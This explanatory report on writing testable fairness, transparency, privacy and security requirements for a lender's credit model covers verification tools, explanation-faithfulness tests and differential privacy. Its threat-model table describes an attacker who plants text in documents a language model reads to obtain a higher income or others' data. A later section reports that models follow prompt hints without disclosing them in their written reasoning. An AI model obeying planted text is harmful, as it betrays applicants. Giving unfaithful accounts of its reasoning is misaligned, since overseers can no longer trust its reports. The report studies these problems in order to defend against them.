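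Ferrara and colleagues' method switches between two tests. It uses the normal approximation when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it starts from a flat prior, which favours no particular rates, and updates it with the observed counts. It then draws random samples from the result to find the plausible range of gaps. They compared the method with a common rule that flags any gap above ten points, on 20 random divisions of the COMPAS records into training and test data. For one small subgroup, the fixed rule flagged about half the divisions and the new test flagged none.

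The new test is more stable, but "no significant violation" in a small group may only mean that there are too few people to tell. The method also drops the tolerance and counts any statistically significant gap as a violation, so a one-point gap would count in a large enough group. A tolerance records how much inequality the stakeholders will accept, which sample size can't determine.

Himmelreich and colleagues keep a fixed standard but base it on sufficiency instead of equality. They ask whether a model's performance reaches at least some level $c$ for every group. Suppose the model is right about 40 of 50 people in a subgroup. The 90% interval for its accuracy runs from 71% to 89%. The optimist would certify the model at any $c$ up to 89%, and the pessimist only up to 71%. The lender can raise the pessimist's figure by collecting more data, but has an incentive to stop collecting it if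 the optimist's figure is used.

Some measures lower the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise one that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. If a model is right for 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall, the gap is 70 points. When the minority makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is only 0.7 points. If the lender collected more records from the minority, raising its share to 20%, and the gap stayed at 70 points, the weighted gap would rise to 14 points. The lender would therefore score worse for gathering the data it needs to improve.

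Combining attributes quickly creates many groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. An equivalence test with 1,100 creditworthy people in each group would require about 2.9 million in total.

Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm, as repeated monitoring does. With 20 independent tests at 5% each, a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the risk to 0.25% per test, but the sample needed to detect a difference between 0.80 and 0.75 rises from about 1,090 to 2,080 per group.

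The problem is reversed for a team that has to prove compliance. If the model must pass all 20 equivalence tests, the risk of wrongly releasing an unfair model stays at 5% without any correction, because that model would have to pass a test it should fail. But a fair model with an 80% chance of passing each independent test has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. To raise that 1% to 80%, the team needs about 2,240 creditworthy people per group instead of 1,100, even if every true gap is zero. A requirement should list the groups it covers before anyone sees the results, so that the auditor can't search until something looks unfair and the developer can't report only the comparisons that look good.

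### When nobody knows who would have repaid

All these calculations assume that the team knows which applicants are creditworthy. The lender never learns this about people it refuses. If it measures the true positive rate only on loans that the model approved, the rate is 100% for every group, because those records leave out the creditworthy applicants whom the model refused.

Suppose 10,000 women apply for loans, the model approves 8,000, and 7,200 of those repay. If none of the 2,000 refused women would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 7,200 / 9,200, or 78%. If the range for men is similar, the team cannot show from these data that the gap between the two rates is below five points, and more applicants would not narrow the range.

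The lender can narrow the estimate of the true positive rate by lending to a random tenth of the women the model would refuse. If 80 of these 200 women repay, each represents ten of the refused women, which gives an estimated 800 creditworthy women among the 2,000. The estimated true positive rate is then 7,200 / 8,000, or 90%, with a 95% interval from about 88% to 92%. The other 120 women default, and the lender bears the losses. Credit bureau records may also show whether some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but these applicants are probably better risks than the people every lender refused.

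Singh and colleagues leave missing data, along with errors in recorded outcomes and group membership, to future work.

### Proving a property of the model

A team can also analyse the model itself by describing the population as a probability distribution and calculating how the model would treat that population. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, the first tool to assess fairness this way.

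In FairSquare's introductory example, a program uses an applicant's college rank and years of experience, but not ethnicity, to decide whom to hire. The population model is a second, short program that generates imaginary applicants and places minority applicants at colleges ranked five places lower. Each applicant is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, and the hired applicants fill a region of that space. FairSquare packs non-overlapping boxes into the region and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower limit on the chance of being hired. Doing the same for rejected applicants gives an upper limit. As the boxes fill more of the space, the limits approach each other. FairSquare proved that the minority's hiring rate was less than 90% of everyone else's. When the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, it proved that the rate exceeded 90% of everyone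 else's.

The limits FairSquare calculates are certain, given the population model, but calculating them was slow. Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 programs that predicted income, each with three population models, and allowed 15 minutes for the main calculation. The tool solved 32 of the 39 problems. The largest neural networks tested had two hidden units, which are the calculating elements between a network's inputs and its output.

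In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) replaced exact calculation with sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, draws simulated people from the population model and runs the classifier on them until it can decide whether the requirement is met. Its bounds stay valid no matter how often it checks whether to stop. The user chooses the acceptable chance of a wrong answer, which Bastani and colleagues set at one in ten billion. VeriFair solved all 39 FairSquare problems in under 200 seconds each.

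VeriFair also handled a network that recognises sketches of dogs, together with networks that generate such sketches, with 16 million parameters between them. The requirement was that the true positive rate for sketches from outside the United States should be at least 85% of the rate for American ones. VeriFair drew 28,000 samples and finished in about ten minutes. The true ratio was about 59%, so the classifier failed the requirement. When the researchers lowered the limit to 59%, almost exactly the true ratio, the tool was still running after 96 hours. Like the equivalence test, proof by sampling needs a very large sample to confirm a requirement that only just holds.

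*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) returns to limits that hold with certainty and computes them faster. The tool divides the input space into boxes and calculates the range of outputs the network can produce on each. If the network approves everyone in a box, or nobody, the tool adds that box's probability to the total and sets the box aside. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the calculation. On the FairSquare problems that both tools solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare.

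The number of inputs is now the main obstacle, and a lender's model may use dozens. On American census data, Boetius and colleagues checked a ten-neuron network with seven inputs in under 30 minutes, but with eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, the tool ran past its one-hour limit. With four inputs, run times barely changed for networks of up to 10,000 neurons, although those networks were no more accurate than small ones.

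Later work has not removed this limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey from July, cites the tool by Boetius and colleagues as a recent method for group fairness. *BaB-prob* (2025) presents another branch-and-bound verifier but tests it on robustness to noise. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), a branch-and-bound method ran out of time on every problem from an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs, while the paper's own method produced usable bounds. *NNV3* (2026), a verification toolkit from September, certifies individual and counterfactual fairness but lists group fairness as future work. Individual fairness is easier to certify because it concerns what the model does with each input, regardless of the population.

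### The population in the proof

A group-fairness proof is only as reliable as the population model it assumes. FairSquare proved one small decision tree fair under a population model that treated all attributes as independent, and proved the same tree unfair under two models that let attributes depend on each other. The tree did not use sex, and any classifier that ignores sex must pass when sex is independent of all other attributes.

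A verification method can also assume a population by default. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that verifies a network by learning a simplified model of how it moves from inputs to decisions. Unless the user provides the real distribution, the method samples every combination of inputs equally often. For the lender, that population would contain as many 19-year-olds with 40 years of employment as with one year, so the lender would learn little about its applicants from a proof about it.

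*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a population model based on census data, and every organisation would verify its software against that model. This would stop developers from choosing a convenient population. However, the people who apply to one lender differ from the general public, and a census does not record who would repay a loan.

That last gap matters for the lender's requirement because verifying true positive rates takes a population model that specifies which imaginary applicants are creditworthy. If engineers fit the model to past loans, they have to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, and the proof then assumes those guesses are correct. VeriFair's one-in-ten-billion error rate covers mistakes in the calculation but not errors in those guesses.

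### Seldonian algorithms

The methods so far test a finished model. Seldonian algorithms build the test into training. The computer scientist Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced them in 2019 and named them after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes the requirement as a function $g$ that is zero or less when a model $\theta$ complies. For the lender, this is

$$g(\theta) = \big|\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}(\theta) - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}(\theta)\big| - 0.05$$

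The user also chooses $\delta$, the acceptable risk of receiving a model that breaks the constraint. A training algorithm $a$ is Seldonian if

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm returns. As with a confidence level, the probability refers to the random draw of the data. The guarantee works as follows:

1. The algorithm randomly splits the data into candidate data and safety data.
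2. In candidate selection, it uses only the candidate data to look for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the safety test. A model that barely meets the constraint would probably fail, so the search leaves a margin.
3. In the safety test, it calculates an upper confidence limit on $g$ from the safety data.
4. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

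The safety data serve the same purpose as held-out test data, so a team that gets "No Solution Found" cannot keep testing new candidates on them until one passes.

For this constraint, the safety test is an equivalence test. Suppose the safety data contain 1,100 creditworthy women and 1,100 creditworthy men. A candidate that approves 80% of the men and 79% of the women passes, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points. A candidate that approves 80% of the men and 77% of the women fails, because its interval reaches 5.9 points, even though the measured gap is 3 points.

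These intervals use the normal approximation, so the 5% risk is approximate. Algorithms that rely on such approximations are called quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality can give a strict guarantee, but it requires more data. Even a candidate with a measured gap of exactly zero needs 1,199 creditworthy people per group to pass, compared with 347 under the normal approximation.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university by predicting their grades from entrance exams. Ordinary methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions limited the difference between these average errors, but returned no solution when they had too little data.

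The algorithm can return "No Solution Found" because there are too few data, the tolerance is too narrow or the constraints are incompatible. The result doesn't show which, so it does not prove that no fair model exists. A returned model can also be useless. For example, a model that approves everybody leaves no gap in approval rates between groups, so the lender should add a second constraint that limits defaults among approved loans.

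Conformal prediction also offers a statistical guarantee. It gives each case a set of possible answers, such as "repay" or "repay or default", and ensures that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, on average over the population. The rate can still differ between groups. For example, coverage is 90% overall if it is 95% for a group that makes up four fifths of applicants and 70% for everyone else. Standard conformal prediction also does not change the underlying model, whereas a Seldonian algorithm searches for a model that meets the user's constraint and withholds any that fails the test.

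The Seldonian guarantee still depends on knowing who would repay, and it covers only the population that supplied the data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Shifty, a training method that offers high-confidence fairness guarantees under demographic shift, a change in the make-up of the population. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) addresses the same problem for audits of group fairness. A lender that plans to enter a new region would need this kind of guarantee before it has any local outcomes to test.

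## How can transparency be required in a form that can be tested?

A demand for transparency can mean at least three things for the lender: publishing documents about its model and data, telling applicants that a model helps decide their applications, or explaining individual decisions. Each needs its own fit criterion, because a lender could publish extensive documents about its model without explaining to a refused applicant why they were refused.

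### Documents and notices

Two templates for documentation are well known. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, which describe why and how somebody collected a dataset, what it contains and which uses suit it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which give a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The lender could write:

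> On the day of release, the lender shall publish the model's intended uses, the period its training and test data cover, the rules for selecting those data, and its error rates for each group. An auditor who runs the archived model on the archived test data shall obtain the same error rates.

An auditor can check this requirement by reading the document and repeating one calculation. The requirement lists specific contents because a document could satisfy a checklist of headings with a "Limitations" section that contains only the sentence "Performance may vary."

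The information that a transparency requirement should call for depends on who will read it. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the engineering standard IEEE P7001, which has a separate transparency scale for each of five groups, including end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A certifier might need to know how the developers verified the system, but most applicants would have little use for that information.

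A notice is the easiest of the three to check. The lender could require its application form to state, before the applicant submits it, that a model will score the application, and require each decision letter to state whether a loan officer reviewed the decision. Testers can check every way of applying (website, telephone, branch) and treat any missing notice as a bug, as in conventional software. Defining a review is harder. An officer who confirms every recommendation within seconds adds little, so the requirement could count a review only if the officer opened the applicant's documents and had the authority to overrule the model.

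Explanations are harder to check because they must accurately describe a model that nobody can read and also make sense to the people who receive them.

### An explanation of what, and for whom?

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) looked at how engineers could elicit, specify and verify explainability, with the long-term aim of certifying it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates the 2019 paper's definition, under which information $E$ explains an aspect $Y$ of a matter $X$ to a target group $G$ in a context $C$ if processing $E$ in that context makes any representative member of $G$ understand that aspect of $X$. A system is explainable by means $M$ if $M$ can produce such an $E$.

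*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) illustrates a simpler version with a car's navigation system. The route leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next junction because the system has received a message about an accident. An engineer would understand this from the message log, but most drivers would need a symbol on the map. The explanation can come from the system itself, a manual or a human expert, so the lender's loan officers could provide it.

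For a refused applicant, the aspect might be which recorded facts led to the refusal, and the context might be reading a letter at home with nobody to ask. Bohlender and Köhl also insist that people must actually understand the aspect, not just feel that they do.

Leue and colleagues prefer a weaker definition, in which an explanation only has to contribute to understanding. This definition suits conversations in which people learn a little at a time, but almost any true statement about the model would meet it. Köhl and colleagues' definition is a better basis for a test, although a tester still has to decide what share of the target group must understand.

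Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed who asks for explanations and what they hope to gain. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists their five classes of stakeholder, which the table applies to the lender with examples of what each might want:

| Class | At the lender | What they might want |
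|---|---|---|
| Users | Loan officers | To know when to overrule the model |
| Developers | Engineers | To find faults and judge whether the model will work in a new region |
| Affected parties | Applicants | To correct errors and learn what would change the decision |
| Deployers | Managers | To show that the lender obeys the law |
| Regulators | Supervisory authority | To detect discrimination |

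Langer and colleagues also distinguish between a system having a property and people being able to tell that it does. A lender's model may be fair even though no applicant can tell. An explanation can help people judge whether the model is fair, but it can't make an unfair model fair. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same distinction to the construction industry.

### A requirement for refused applicants

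Practitioners find it hard to turn such needs into requirements. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck, participants who wrote explainability requirements in structured English were unsure how to make them measurable. Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026) report in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* that researchers have mostly studied how to elicit and analyse these requirements, and less often how to specify and validate them.

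In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), Obaidi, Droste and colleagues list ten properties that a transparency requirement should have, including verifiability and completeness. They built the list into a writing tool based on a language model. One requirement written with the tool was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but it did not specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to test them.

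The lender's draft, "Decisions shall be explainable", has the same gaps. A fuller version, with invented limits, is:

> This requirement applies when the lender refuses a personal loan of up to €20,000 because of the model. Within five days, the lender shall send the applicant a letter written for adults with no financial training. The letter shall name the three factors that contributed most to the refusal and list the recorded value of every factor the model used. It shall also describe changes within the applicant's control that would have led to approval, or state that there are none. When a tester enters only those changes, the model shall approve the application. Before release, 200 past applicants with no financial training, chosen at random, shall each receive a fictional applicant's bank papers and a refusal letter containing one wrong value. At least 170 shall find the wrong value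 within 15 minutes.

If 170 of the 200 succeed, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 80% of such applicants could find the error.

The changes described in the letter are a counterfactual explanation, and testers can check them exactly by rerunning the model with those changes. If the letter states that no change would help, testers have to search for one that would, which is harder. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual explanations from recourse, which concerns what applicants can do. For example, "You would have been approved if you were ten years older" may be true, but an applicant can't act on it.

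The letter lists the recorded values because a counterfactual explanation may not reveal a mistake. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have qualified, she can work out that hers is already lower and that the records are wrong. But the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have qualified, and she would not discover the error.

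The requirement still doesn't define which factors "contributed most to the refusal".

### Testing whether the reasons are true

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. The most common tests change the factors that the explanation names and measure how the model's score responds. Let $s(x)$ be the score that counts towards refusing applicant $x$, and let $R$ be the set of named factors. Two tests are

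$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the application with the named factors replaced by neutral values, and $x^{R}$ is the application with everything except the named factors replaced. The first test, comprehensiveness, should give a large fall in the score. The second, sufficiency, should give a small one. Deletion and insertion scores extend the idea by removing or restoring factors one at a time, starting with the most important.

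The tests can disagree, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove. One of their examples concerns an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of credit cards add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The tests would rank two possible letters in opposite orders:

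| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent enquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments, heavy card use | 7 | 6.5 |

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing reasons by Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every possible order of replacing the factors. This method splits the 4 shared points equally, so the letter would name missed payments and recent enquiries. But if the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6, correcting the card use alone would cut this applicant's score from 9.5 to 5.5 and secure the loan, while correcting either named factor alone would not. If the card record is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

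Testing each factor alone doesn't solve the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one doesn't remove it. A test that corrects one factor at a time would then identify neither as a cause.

The result also depends on the neutral values. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a reference applicant who had a favourable value for every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant who only just qualifies, because a refused applicant needs to know where they fell short of approval. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the Shapley rule does not determine which reference applicants to use. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that deletion and insertion tests rank explanation methods very differently depending on the replacement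 values.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these tests disagree because they check different claims, so measuring more accurately would not make them agree. The lender therefore has to choose one claim. If the letter is meant to help people correct errors and qualify next time, "contributed most" could mean the smallest set of factors whose correction would lead to approval, measured against an applicant who just qualifies.

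### Stability

An applicant who applies twice with the same data might reasonably expect the same reasons. Engineers can test this by retraining the model and comparing the explanations.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally good at telling defaulters from other customers, with a 77.4% to 78.1% chance of giving a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's inputs by importance using SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Whether an input kept a consistent rank across the models depended on how important it was.

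These rankings describe each model's behaviour across all customers, so they don't show how often the reasons given to an individual would change. To test that directly, the lender could require that at least two of the three reasons stay the same for 95% of the applicants whom both the old and the retrained model refuse.

Stability is not evidence that an explanation is true, since letters that always gave low income as the reason would be perfectly stable. Accurate reasons can also change when a model is replaced. If two inputs carry similar information, the old model may rely on one and the new model on the other.

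### Testing explanations on people

A tester can ask people to predict what the model will do, find an error, or choose an action that would change the decision. These tasks give better evidence than asking people whether an explanation helped, because explanations can make people more confident without improving their judgement.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident but no more accurate after seeing an explanation of an AI system's answer. The 27 participants each solved up to 16 visual puzzles. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw the explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first,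 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The last rise was statistically significant.

Explanations did help in another of their experiments, in which 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%. This is probably because people can check a verbal argument step by step, which is harder with a pattern of shapes. Loan decisions fall in between, because a loan officer can check whether an applicant missed three payments but not whether the applicant will repay.

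Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI system. Some received no explanation, and others received feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. While participants could see the AI's prediction, the group with ranges estimated prices better than the group without explanations. But when participants had to predict the AI's output for new houses, no group did significantly better than another. The group with ranges was still more willing to let the AI decide. Röber and colleagues interpret the better price estimates as improved understanding, but people could also have improved by staying closer to the AI's prediction. Relying on the AI was often sensible here, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own.

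Test results also depend on who the testers are. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which an AI system disagreed with a person's first answer. When given text explanations, people with no experience of AI wrongly trusted the system 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. A lender that tested its letters on its own engineers could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

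### Why a plausible explanation may be false

People judge an explanation partly by whether it matches what they expect, and a false explanation can match better than a true one. If a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, a letter giving high debts as the reason would probably be more convincing than one giving the real reason.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the reasoning the model had written before answering. Another saw an argument that a different model had written afterwards to support the answer. Participants said the later argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the original reasoning,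 although the second model had no access to the first one's workings.

Palod and colleagues conclude that both kinds of text persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only in part:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
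| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the model's own reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A separate question is whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. The lender could run a similar test by submitting an application twice, once with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model refuses only the version with the note but gives the applicant's debts as the reason, that explanation is incomplete at best.

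Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes changing the facts presented as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies.

The evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. A lender should therefore test its chosen model on its intended task.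 Passing a hint test shows only that the model discloses the type of influence tested.

### Interpretable models or explanations added afterwards?

The lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. In the best-known case for such models, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. She also disputed that readable models are usually less accurate. A few short rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the tool behind the dispute over fairness in American courts.

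For the lender, a readable model might be a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. A scorecard would remove the disagreement between the two faithfulness tests. Comprehensiveness would be the sum of the points for the factors named in the letter, and sufficiency would be the sum of the points for the rest, with all points measured relative to the reference applicant. The two sums always add up to the same total, so the letter that does best on one test also does best on the other. The lender would still have to choose the reference applicant.

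The main argument for opaque models is that they perform better. No known short set of rules recognises pedestrians or reads payslips as well as a neural network. Transparent models also have limits, since few applicants could follow a scorecard with 80 factors, and a published scorecard is easier to game. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) found in interviews about factory machinery that all interviewees preferred transparent models if they performed as well as opaque ones, but opinions differed when performance was unequal. Data scientists were fairly open to opaque models that had passed thorough statistical tests or came with explanations added afterwards.

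In lending, a scorecard and an opaque model benefit different applicants. If the scorecard wrongly refuses 12% of people who would repay and the opaque model refuses 10%, the opaque model gives loans to 20 more of every 1,000 such people. With the scorecard, everyone who is refused gets an exact account of how their score was calculated. The lender could require its engineers to build both and allow the opaque model only if they show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly refuses fewer people by at least an agreed margin.

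## How are privacy and security specified when an attacker chooses the test?

A low error rate on ordinary cases offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for the cases where the model fails. If the lender's model approves one forged application in 1,000, a fraudster who submits 1,000 different forgeries has a 63% chance of getting at least one loan.

The lender can't require that no attack ever succeeds, since someone with full control of its servers could simply replace the model. A privacy or security requirement therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The lender might write three:

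| Attacker | Knows | Can do | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker with a copy of the model | One person's finances | Run the model any number of times | To learn whether that person ever had a loan |
| Dishonest applicant | The questions on the form | Change any answer that nobody verifies | A loan they would otherwise be refused |
| Sender of a false document | That a language model reads the documents | Put any text in them | A higher recorded income, or other applicants' data |

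Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of attacker access: the whole model, its scores, or only its final answers. At every level they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers little security.

### Memorisation and membership inference

A model often fits its training records better than new ones. Suppose Anna repaid a loan and the lender trained its model on her record. The model might give her a 97% chance of repaying but people with nearly identical finances only about 90%. Someone who knows Anna's finances could enter them, notice the unusually high score and guess that she was once a customer. This attack, called membership inference, reveals only that Anna had a loan, but if the lender had trained the model on customers in debt counselling, it would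 reveal that she had been in counselling, which is more sensitive.

A model can also memorise a record well enough to reproduce it. Researchers test language models for this by entering the beginning of a training document and checking whether the model completes it word for word.

Averages are misleading here too. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 people who are in the training data and 1,000 who are not. If it identifies 20 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, its expected accuracy is 50.5%. That is barely better than chance, even though the attack has revealed for certain that those 20 people were in the training data.

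### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of a computation. In this case the output is the trained model, and the training has to involve some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

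$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$S$ could be the set of models that give Anna a score above 95%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, including her record can make such a model at most 11% more likely.

The definition also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that Anna's record is in the data. With $\delta = 0$, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's guess is right with a probability of at most

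$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}$$

*Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) derives this cap, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends it to other starting odds. The last column below applies to an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna was a customer:

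| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in odds | Cap from even odds | Cap from a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The lender can also choose $\varepsilon$ by first deciding how certain an attacker may become, as *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) suggests. If an attacker who starts with even odds may become at most 60% sure, $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

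Real attacks often do much worse than the cap allows, because differential privacy protects Anna even from an attacker who knows every other record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers a weaker attacker, who knows only the pool of people from which the lender randomly picked half. Some procedures limit this attacker to 67% accuracy even though they don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$. A lender that accepts a large $\varepsilon$ is relying on attackers having limited knowledge, so it should state that assumption in its threat model.

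### What it does not promise

In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy does not guarantee this, because its definition limits a change in probability and does not cover data that leave the database some other way.

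In a draft of the guidelines, Near and Darais (2023) explain that differential privacy also does not stop people from drawing conclusions about an individual from facts about a population. If the lender's model shows that self-employed people in their twenties often default, anyone can apply that finding to a 25-year-old plumber who has never borrowed from the lender. His data played no part in the result, so the guarantee does not cover any resulting harm to him. The guarantee also does not protect the original records if someone steals the database, or limit what people can learn from exact statistics that the lender publishes from the same data.

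The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures, including total ones. A procedure that publishes the full record of one borrower chosen at random from $n$ can satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. A lender with 100,000 borrowers therefore needs a $\delta$ far below 0.00001.

The two numbers also trade off. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can be reported as $\varepsilon = 1.45$ with $\delta = 10^{-2}$ or as $\varepsilon = 4.39$ with $\delta = 10^{-20}$. A supplier who quotes only $\varepsilon$ can make it as small as they like by choosing a large enough $\delta$.

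### Training with noise

For each record in a batch, ordinary training calculates the adjustment to the model's parameters that would improve its prediction. It applies the average adjustment, then moves on to another batch. The usual private version, called DP-SGD, draws each batch at random and shrinks any record's adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, which limits each borrower's influence on the total. It then adds random noise in proportion to that size to hide most of the remaining influence. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all the batches and calculates $\varepsilon$ for a chosen $\delta$.

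Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in this way. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 pieces of text in each batch, and the guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ with $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The developers tested the model for memorisation using about a million passages from the training data. They entered 50 tokens (short fragments of text) from each passage and compared the model's continuation with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but detected some in every Gemma model trained without noise.

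The noise made the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The loss can be even larger when $\varepsilon$ is small. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The best private classifier reached 60% accuracy with $\varepsilon$ near 1, and exceeding 80% required an $\varepsilon$ of about 8. Accuracy without privacy is above 99%.

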